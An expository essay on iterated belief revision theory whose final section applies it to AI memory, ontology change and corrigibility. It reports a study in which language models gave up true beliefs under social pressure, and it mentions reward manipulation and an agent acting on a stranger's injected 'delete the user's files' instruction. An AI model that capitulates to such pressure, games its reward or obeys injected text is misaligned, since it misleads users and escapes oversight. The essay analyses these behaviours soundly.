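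Ordinary information produces the same conflict, without anyone learning a contradiction. Suppose Abe believes only that Ms. Smith will vote for the steel subsidy (q), and Bob believes only that she will vote for it if and only if the Liberal Party supports it (p↔q). Both learn that the party supports it, so both now have the belief set Cn(p∧q). Then both learn that it does not. DP2 requires each man to end up as if he had never heard the first report, so Abe expects Smith to vote for the subsidy and Bob expects her not to. But if revision depended only on the belief set, they would have to agree.

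Freund and Lehmann concluded that AGM was the wrong framework for studying repeated revision. Under the postulate they thought fitted it best, the result of revising K does not depend on K whenever the input contradicts K. In Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version, the agent instead revises an epistemic state, which contains a plausibility ordering as well as a belief set, and the result is a new epistemic state. Abe and Bob can then have the same belief set but different epistemic states, which removes the conflict.

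### The red bird

The four postulates still leave a great deal open, as one of Darwiche and Pearl's own examples shows. An agent sees a strange animal and believes it is a bird. When the animal comes closer, the agent sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and reports that it is not a bird. The agent should presumably go on believing that the animal is red, since its color has nothing to do with whether it is a bird, but the postulates do not require this.

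Whether it does depends on how it reordered the possible worlds when it learned "red". Natural revision, proposed by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, moves only the most plausible red worlds to the front and keeps the rest in the same order. Lexicographic revision, proposed by Abhaya Nayak, moves every red world ahead of every non-red one.

| | Worlds from most to least plausible |
|---|---|
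| Before learning "red" | Red bird and non-red bird (tied); red non-bird and non-red non-bird (tied) |
| After natural revision | Red bird; non-red bird; red non-bird and non-red non-bird (tied) |
| After lexicographic revision | Red bird; red non-bird; non-red bird; non-red non-bird |

When the agent learns that the animal is not a bird, only the non-bird worlds remain. After natural revision, these worlds are tied, so the agent no longer believes the animal is red. After lexicographic revision, the red non-bird world ranks first, so the agent still believes the animal is red. Both methods satisfy DP1 to DP4.

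Boutilier's natural revision aims to change the ordering as little as possible, but small changes to the ordering can cause large losses of belief. When new information contradicts what the agent believes, natural revision returns it to the latest point at which its beliefs were consistent with that information. The agent then reasons as though it had observed nothing between that point and the new information.

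Jin and Thielscher proposed an Independence postulate to prevent this. If learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, then an agent that learns p and then q must believe p. Hearing that the animal is not a bird would not by itself make the agent think that it isn't red, so the agent must still believe that it is red. Lexicographic revision satisfies Independence, but natural revision doesn't. However, lexicographic revision protects the earlier observation more strongly than this example requires. Suppose the expert says that the animal is a beaver, and the agent has always thought beavers are brown. Since every red world now outranks every non-red one, the agent concludes that it has met a red beaver and doesn't question whether it saw the color correctly. Jin and Thielscher consider lexicographic revision suitable only for an agent with full confidence in its evidence.

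Restrained revision, which Richard Booth and Thomas Meyer introduced in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), is more cautious and also preserves the belief. It moves the most plausible red worlds to the front and otherwise uses redness only to break ties. This ranks the red non-bird above the non-red one, but still lets the agent who meets a beaver conclude that it is brown.

A more direct way to protect the belief about color is to require new information to leave unrelated beliefs alone. The logician Rohit Parikh proposed an axiom of this kind for beliefs that divide into parts with no atomic sentences in common. The axiom is compatible with the AGM postulates, but *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis et al., 2019) found that it is inconsistent with Independence. The paper also found that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates exclude a whole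 class of intuitive methods, including Mukesh Dalal's, which ranks worlds by how many atomic facts would have to change to reach them from the agent's current beliefs.

### Ranking functions and their critics

A plausibility ordering records which worlds are more plausible than others, but not by how much. In 1988 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn added numbers to measure the difference. A ranking function κ gives every world a degree of surprise (0, 1, 2 and so on), where 0 means the world would not surprise the agent at all. At least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a sentence is the rank of the least surprising world where it is true. An agent believes p with firmness n if κ(¬p) = n and n is greater than 0.

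An agent that learns p also needs to decide how firmly to believe it. If it settles on firmness n, it shifts all the p-worlds together until the lowest has rank 0, and all the ¬p-worlds together until the lowest has rank n:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(p), if p is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬p) + n, if p is false in w

Suppose the agent first believes with firmness 2 that the animal is a bird, then accepts "red" with firmness 1 and "not a bird" with firmness 3.

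| World | At first | After "red" | After "not a bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Non-red bird | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Red non-bird | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-red non-bird | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The agent ends up believing as firmly as before that the animal is red. DP1 and DP2 hold because all the worlds in a group move by the same amount. Contraction needs no separate theory, because an agent can give up its belief in p by setting n to 0.

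The difficulty is choosing n, and Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern found no well-motivated way to do it in *Belief Revision: A Critique* (1996). Darwiche and Pearl's 1994 method gave newly accepted information a firmness of 1, the lowest possible, which seemed ad hoc to Friedman and Halpern. Their larger complaint was that researchers kept proposing postulates without describing the situation they were meant for, particularly whether the agent knows its observations are true or merely believes them.

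This makes a difference even when an observation adds no new belief. Suppose an agent believes that a bridge is open and, more firmly, that a ferry is running. If it hears that one of the two is closed, it concludes that the bridge is closed. But if it has first seen that the bridge is open, it concludes that the ferry is closed. This agent violates a postulate Lehmann had proposed, under which learning something one already believes never affects later revisions. If observations are always knowledge, an agent also never learns p and then ¬p, so DP2 never applies.

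Robert Stalnaker gave a counterexample to DP2 in a 2009 paper on iterated revision. Two coins land in separate rooms, and two witnesses lead an agent to believe that both landed heads. Two more reliable witnesses then report, independently but at the same moment, that coin A landed tails and that coin B landed tails. Finally, an even more reliable witness says that coin A landed heads. Nobody has challenged the latest report on coin B, so the agent should still believe that it landed tails. But the final report contradicts the conjunction "A and B both landed tails". If the agent took in that conjunction as one piece of information, DP2 requires the agent to reason as though it had never heard the conjunction, and so to go back to believing that coin B landed heads. Similarly, if an agent with no prior opinions learns a thousand unrelated facts as one conjunction, and then learns that one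 of them is false, DP2 requires it to discard the other 999.

A defender of DP2 can have the agent take in the reports one at a time. Lexicographic revision and ranking functions then both preserve the belief about coin B. But the agent must then know which information came from separate sources, and a plausibility ordering does not record this. Stalnaker concluded that a theory that cannot represent such facts can offer little of substance about repeated revision. The coin case supports at least a weaker conclusion, that DP2 is safe only for information that must be accepted or rejected as a whole.

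### Machine learning as repeated revision

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) models the many small changes a neural network undergoes in training as changes of belief. It covers simple feed-forward networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose single output is rounded to 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs is a possible world, and the network's belief set at any moment corresponds to the worlds for which it outputs 1.

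Aravanis proved that if the output for each combination of inputs changes at most once during training, Darwiche–Pearl operations can reproduce the whole sequence of changes. Every update of the network's weights then amounts to a lexicographic revision by one sentence followed by a contraction by another. Training may not meet this condition, since an output can flip back and forth. Two small networks met it in the paper's examples. One learned to detect whether at least two of three inputs were 1. The other learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and got 29 of its 30 training images right, but Aravanis reported outputs for only those 30 images, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

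The theorem shows only that the updates can be described in terms of belief change. Aravanis constructs the two sentences for each update from the network's belief set after that update, so they redescribe the update and could not have predicted it. Aravanis also cites a result more relevant to how an agent should revise. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets proved that lexicographic revision can, under suitable assumptions, reach the truth wherever any learning method could, while natural revision in general cannot.

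### The Ramsey test and Gärdenfors's theorem

An agent's plausibility ordering determines what it would believe on learning any given sentence. It would be convenient to store this information in the belief set itself, as beliefs of the form "if A, then B", and do without a separate ordering. The Ramsey test, which Stalnaker developed in 1968 from a footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, provides a way to do so:

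A > B ∈ K if and only if B ∈ K∗A

Here A > B means the ordinary "if A, then B", not the logician's A→B, which is true whenever A is false. An agent accepts "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" exactly when it would believe that the gardener is guilty after learning that the butler is innocent.

In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test conflicts with the AGM postulates, because the test implies monotonicity, which means that if K is contained in H, then K∗A is contained in H∗A. Suppose B is in K∗A. By the test, A > B is in K, so it is also in H, and by the test again, B is in H∗A.

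Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal ran a race that only one person can have won. Let A, B and C be the sentences "Ann won", "Bea won" and "Cal won". No two can be true together, and each is consistent with the agent's belief set K.

1. The agent expands K by A∨B and then revises by B∨C. The two are consistent, so Preservation keeps A∨B and Success adds B∨C. Together they imply B, and therefore ¬C.
2. Since A implies A∨B, the set K+(A∨B) is contained in K+A. By monotonicity, ¬C is also in (K+A)∗(B∨C).
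3. If the agent starts from K+(A∨C) instead, revising by B∨C gives C, and therefore ¬B. This set is also contained in K+A, so ¬B is in (K+A)∗(B∨C) as well.
4. By Success, (K+A)∗(B∨C) contains B∨C. It therefore contains a contradiction, although B∨C is consistent, and this violates Consistency.

The AGM postulates and the Ramsey test can hold together only in trivial cases, where no belief set leaves three mutually exclusive possibilities open. Freund and Lehmann gave a shorter proof that monotonicity conflicts with AGM, but it uses the inconsistent belief set, which contains every other belief set. Gärdenfors's proof starts only from consistent belief sets.

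In the race example, an agent that learns only that Ann or Bea won has reason to accept "if Bea or Cal won, Bea did", and one that learns only that Ann or Cal won has just as much reason to accept "if Bea or Cal won, Cal did". An agent that learns that Ann won has learned something stronger than either, so expansion forces it to accept both conditionals, although it has no reason to favor Bea over Cal.

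Agents can easily lose conditional beliefs when they learn new facts. In *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Lindström imagines someone who believes that an old oak will still stand if there is a storm tomorrow, and then learns that the oak has termites. This person gives up no belief about the facts but should probably give up the conditional. Agents can also gain conditionals by giving up beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest who stops believing that the man next door is deaf comes to believe that practicing the trumpet at night would keep him awake. Gaining a belief this way violates the Inclusion postulate for contraction.

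### Ways out

Gärdenfors saw a choice between the Ramsey test and Preservation. Dropping the test leaves the theory without an account of what it is to accept a conditional. One odd consequence of combining the test with Preservation is that anyone who believes A and C must also accept "if A, then C", even if A and C are unrelated. Gärdenfors (1987), in *Variations on the Ramsey test*, formulated weaker tests that avoid this consequence but found that they led to the same triviality result. *Partial monotonicity and a new version of the Ramsey test* offers a version that is consistent with Gärdenfors's postulates, but it replaces full monotonicity with a restricted form.

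To block Gärdenfors's proof, a weakened Preservation would have to let an agent that was certain that Ann or Bea won drop this belief on learning that Bea or Cal won, even though the new information gives it no reason to. The case of the snowbound train may make weakening Preservation seem attractive, but it doesn't support going this far, because the agent there was less than certain of what it believed.

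Neil Tennant argued in *Belief-Revision, the Ramsey Test, Monotonicity, and the So-Called Impossibility Results* (2008) that people had misread the theorem. In step 1 the new information is consistent with the agent's beliefs, so the change is an expansion, while in step 2 it contradicts the belief that Ann won, so the change is a genuine revision. The proof fails if monotonicity applies only to genuine revisions, and Tennant proved that this restricted principle is consistent with a slightly adjusted AGM theory. However, the Ramsey test is supposed to cover conditionals whether their antecedents call for expansion or revision. Suppose an agent accepts "if Bea or Cal won, Bea did" because of an expansion, and still accepts it after learning that Ann won. Applying the test to a genuine revision then brings the contradiction back. Tennant's distinction therefore preserves monotonicity for revisions,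 but not a Ramsey test that treats all conditionals alike.

Levi's solution was to keep conditionals out of belief sets. On his view they are neither true nor false, so an agent can accept them by the Ramsey test without believing them in the way it believes facts. K can then be contained in H even though an agent with belief set H rejects some conditionals that an agent with belief set K accepts, and monotonicity no longer follows. Leitgeb's *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (2010) developed a related view in which conditionals only guide inference, and showed that the Ramsey test and Preservation both follow from that view's postulates. Lindström objects that Levi's version gives no way to evaluate a conditional inside another, such as "if A, then if B, then C".

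One can also allow conditionals in belief sets but apply Preservation and the other postulates only to beliefs without conditionals. Lindström defends a version of this by arguing that what a conditional means depends on the beliefs of the person using it. Someone who knows only that Bizet was French can truly say "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French", while someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian would say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. An agent whose beliefs change may therefore stop accepting a conditional sentence while keeping every proposition it accepted. Lindström proved that the Ramsey test, Success, Consistency and Preservation are compatible on this reading. But Success can fail for conditionals, since revising by one may change what it means.

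This restriction fits the race and oak tree examples better than weakening Preservation does, because in both cases the agent has reason to give up a conditional but no reason to give up a fact. It does not determine which conditionals the agent should keep, a question Darwiche and Pearl tried to answer with constraints on the plausibility ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised in July 2026, researchers do not generally accept any AGM-style operation as adequate for conditionals.

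## Can these rules guide an AI that revises its world model or its values?

Many AI agents built on language models keep notes about the user, the task and past decisions in a memory outside the model. Changing these notes is close to what AGM theory describes, because the notes are sentences that the agent can add, remove or replace.

### Factual memory

Suppose an assistant notes that its user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a review at 3 p.m. that day is feasible, and stores this conclusion as a second note with no link to the first. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, which contradicts the first note but not the second. An assistant that corrects only contradicted notes may still schedule the review. The AGM postulates permit this. Unless the assistant also believes that the review needs the user to be free, "the review is feasible" is consistent with the flight,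 and an assistant that gives up as little as possible will keep it. A belief base would avoid the mistake if the conclusion were only derived from the first note and not stored separately.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a memory system designed to recover such links. StateGraph picks out pairs of notes that may be connected, for example because they concern the same event. For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second note would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second note would not hold, and weak if the first note only adds to the support for the second. When a note becomes invalid, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent note only if nothing else supports it, then checks the notes that depended on the withdrawn one. It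 marks weakly dependent notes as uncertain.

To test StateGraph, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 cases and sorted them by the number of steps between the changed fact and the notes it undermines. They used an F1 score, which is high only if a system withdraws most of the notes that have lost their support and few others. At one step, StateGraph scored 82.7 and a rival system called CUPMem scored 75.8. At three or more steps, StateGraph scored 75.1, CUPMem scored 49.1, and a language model that reread the whole history without a stored graph scored 25.7.

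Each depth had only 10 to 15 cases, and the team built its own version of CUPMem and ran no significance tests. The comparisons that add or remove parts of StateGraph are more informative. Removing the "would it still hold?" test raised the rate of wrongful withdrawals from 5.2% to 19.0%. Adding StateGraph's method of following dependencies to CUPMem raised CUPMem's score at three or more steps from 49.1 to 61.7. Tracking reasons therefore seems to help, although the same language model proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes.

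*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park 2026) applies the AGM postulates to Kumiho, a commercial memory system whose vendor published the paper. Kumiho keeps a belief base of simple entries, such as "color preference: warm tones". A new version of an entry replaces the old one, which stays in an archive. Park offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality, as well as two postulates for belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment. These last two require an agent contracting by p to give up only beliefs that help to imply p. Park rejects Recovery, arguing that adding one belief back should not restore everything archived with it, and leaves open whether Kumiho satisfies Superexpansion and Subexpansion.

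The proofs do not fit together well. The proof of Consistency assumes that entries are logically independent, so no two can contradict each other. On that assumption, "cool tones" is consistent with "warm tones", and Vacuity requires the system to keep both when a user's taste changes. In Park's own example, it keeps only the new one. If the two entries do conflict, Vacuity is not violated, but the argument for Consistency fails. Relevance and Core-Retainment also fail when one entry holds several unrelated beliefs, because contracting by one of them removes the others too. Kumiho passed all 49 of the vendor's automated tests, but these check the software in chosen scenarios and cannot fix the problems in the proofs.

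Contraction in Kumiho also removes only beliefs that an entry states outright. If the base contains "Tweety is a bird" and "if Tweety is a bird, it flies", an instruction to give up "Tweety flies" removes neither entry, and the base still implies that Tweety flies. Park chose this to avoid computing what the base implies.

That computation can take a long time. Almeida and Casals describe exact AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete. The worst case is at least this hard because, if an agent starts with no beliefs except logical truths, deciding whether it believes q after revising by p means deciding whether q follows from p, which is a standard co-NP-complete problem. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP. Some methods of revision can be harder still. Kumiho avoids this computation by never checking at runtime what its entries imply.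 StateGraph relies on a language model's judgment instead, which takes about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case.

### When the concepts change

An agent may also replace its ontology, the set of states and entities it uses to model its environment. If its goal was defined in the old ontology, the agent then faces what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it no longer knows which states meet its goal.

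Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since its possible perceptions stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

De Blanc's method instead translates the goal. It covers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way and need not be an exact inverse. Good maps let either model stand in for the other:

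φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

Under the first condition, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give about the same answer as the new model. The conditions on A require the two models to predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total divergence. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its old counterparts, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

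In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table below shows the counterparts given by the best maps from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which de Blanc does not consider.

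| New location | Old counterpart | Utility if the goal was location 4, the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still aims for the right-hand end, as expected, but this case is easy because the right-hand end looks the same in both models. If the goal had been the third of four locations, the agent would now prefer the fourth of five and give the middle location half value. That may be right, but the old goal doesn't determine whether it is, because it was never meant to distinguish among three locations between the ends.

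AGM theory does not cover this kind of change, and de Blanc does not discuss the theory. AGM revision changes which sentences of one fixed language an agent believes, and the agent's plausibility ordering ranks only the possible worlds that this language can describe. If the language names four locations and cannot mention a fifth, the agent cannot take "I am at the fifth location" as the input to a revision. A language that could count locations would handle the corridor, but it could handle the move from atoms to quantum states only if the designers had supplied the concepts of quantum physics in advance.

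Eschenbach and Özçep, in *Ontology-Revision Operators Based on Reinterpretation*, find AGM operators "not directly applicable" even to a milder problem, in which two agents use the same word differently. For example, a customer's software agent asks a bookseller's agent for cheap books and learns from the reply that the seller counts more books as cheap than the customer does. AGM revision would remove some of the customer's statements about cheap books as false, though nothing was wrong with them. Eschenbach and Özçep instead keep both meanings, give one of them a new symbol, and add "bridging axioms" to relate them, such as that everything cheap in the customer's sense is cheap in the seller's.

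A goal could survive such a change by continuing to refer to the customer's own concept. But the agent has to guess how the two meanings are related, and Eschenbach and Özçep show that strong guesses can keep a term's meaning from ever settling. Keeping an old concept also helps little if it no longer corresponds to anything clear in the new model, as with the classical agent's atoms.

Readers raised two objections to de Blanc's method in an online forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it was too early to look for specific algorithms when choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc concedes part of this, calling the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Another reader asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution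 comes first. De Blanc's total counts mismatches in both directions, so it stays the same if the old and new models trade places, which makes the asymmetry less of a problem. But de Blanc doesn't argue for this measure over others, which might select different maps.

Another reply is that some agents never have an ontological crisis. If designers state an agent's goal and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in a single ontology, the agent never abandons that ontology. It tries to fit surprising observations into the old terms, or becomes increasingly confused, and its utility function still applies. This solves the formal problem but not the practical one, because what the agent now pursues under the name of "temperature" may not be what its designers meant. De Blanc suggests a similar approach for real systems, in which the agent starts with probabilities for many ontologies and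 its designers have the utility function translated into all of them before switching the agent on. This works only for ontologies the designers have included.

### Preferences and norms

AGM theory can apply to values as well as beliefs if its sentences express preferences. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the language consists of sentences such as a ≥ b ("a is at least as good as b") and their logical combinations. Suppose an agent holds a ≥ b and b ≥ c, and then learns that c is better than a. If preferences must be transitive, the first two imply a ≥ c, which contradicts what the agent learned. As with Tweety, the agent must choose which premise to give up.

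If the agent gives up b ≥ c, it ranks c first, then a, then b. If it gives up a ≥ b, it ranks b first, then c, then a. Either way, transitivity makes the agent adopt the reverse of the preference it gave up. The postulates allow both results, and also allow the agent to give up both preferences and have no view about b. To choose among these options, the agent also needs a ranking of how firmly it holds each preference.

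The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and later writers found that AGM theory needed modification to model changes in preferences. Hansson's model lets an agent revise and contract its preferences, and also add or remove the alternatives it is considering. This slightly relaxes AGM's assumption of a fixed language, though adding an option is a much smaller change than adopting a new ontology. AGM theory also needs changes to handle norms, even though it grew partly out of work on law. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo had to include time explicitly in their model of legislation because a law can apply retroactively.

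Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* compares Hansson's approach with a Bayesian model by Richard Bradley, and criticizes the Bayesian model for disregarding information in the agent's preferences, such as which options are similar and where the ranking is incomplete. Both models start after some preference has changed and specify how to restore consistency. They don't address whether the agent should have accepted the change.

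### Should an agent accept every input?

For an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants, preference sentences are ordinary beliefs about that person, and evidence can show them to be false. It is less clear what it would mean for a system to "learn" that its own preferences should be different. Under the Success postulate, the system would have to adopt any consistent preference it receives as input, which would give control of its values to whoever supplies the input.

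Because Success is controversial even for factual beliefs, logicians have developed several alternatives to it. In David Makinson's screened revision, the agent has core beliefs that it never gives up, and it revises by p only if p is consistent with them. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises normally by any sentence in a set C of credible sentences and ignores all others. A third approach, selective revision, lets the agent accept only part of the new information.

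If screened revision were applied to values, it could prevent anyone from persuading a system to abandon a rule against deceiving users. It would protect a mistaken rule equally well, even from designers trying to correct it. The logic does not determine which sentences belong in the protected core.

Hase and colleagues discuss AGM theory and connect belief revision with corrigibility, a term from AI alignment for a system that humans can modify even when it has an incentive to resist. A completely corrigible language model would accept any edit to its beliefs, as the Success postulate requires. They would want a model to adopt a universally trusted belief however much it conflicted with its existing beliefs. But nobody can say what else should change after a drastic edit. If a model came to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also conclude that the Apollo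 astronauts brought back cheese and that NASA lied about it. Developers would most like to test their control over a model on its central beliefs, but they have no correct answer to compare it with in those cases. AGM theory offers little help, because the answer depends on how the agent ranks very remote possible worlds.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether language models resist changes to beliefs of this kind. They used five beliefs: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then told the model that it was only repeating its training data, appealed to its friendship with the user, used its earlier concessions to argue against it, or criticized its way of arguing.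 None of this was evidence about the claim. They said the model had "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment.

The study tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, with five conversations for each combination of model and belief. Every model capitulated at least once. Appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to make all of the older models capitulate. Some of the newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and gave way only to longer arguments. They typically conceded that they could not independently verify their own reasoning, then treated this as a reason to doubt the specific belief. An agent with a highly entrenched belief about the shape of the Earth would have questioned the concession, or the inference from it, before giving up that belief.

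Sokol and colleagues do not report how often models capitulated, so a model that failed once in five conversations counts the same as one that failed every time. They also did not test less central beliefs for comparison, so the models may protect their central beliefs more than others, but not enough to withstand this much pressure. The study also did not include moral claims, which would be closer to a test of values.

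A system should ideally accept a drastic correction from a trusted source and also resist pressure that comes with no evidence. To do both, it has to consider who supplied the input and on what grounds. AGM revision uses neither, because its result depends only on the agent's prior beliefs, its plausibility ordering and the sentence p. Credibility-limited revision has the same limitation. Its set C contains sentences rather than sources, so an agent would respond to "delete the user's files" the same way whether it came from the user or from a stranger's email. One remedy is to change the input from p to "the user said p". Success then requires only that the agent believe the user said p, and the agent's plausibility ordering determines whether it also believes p.
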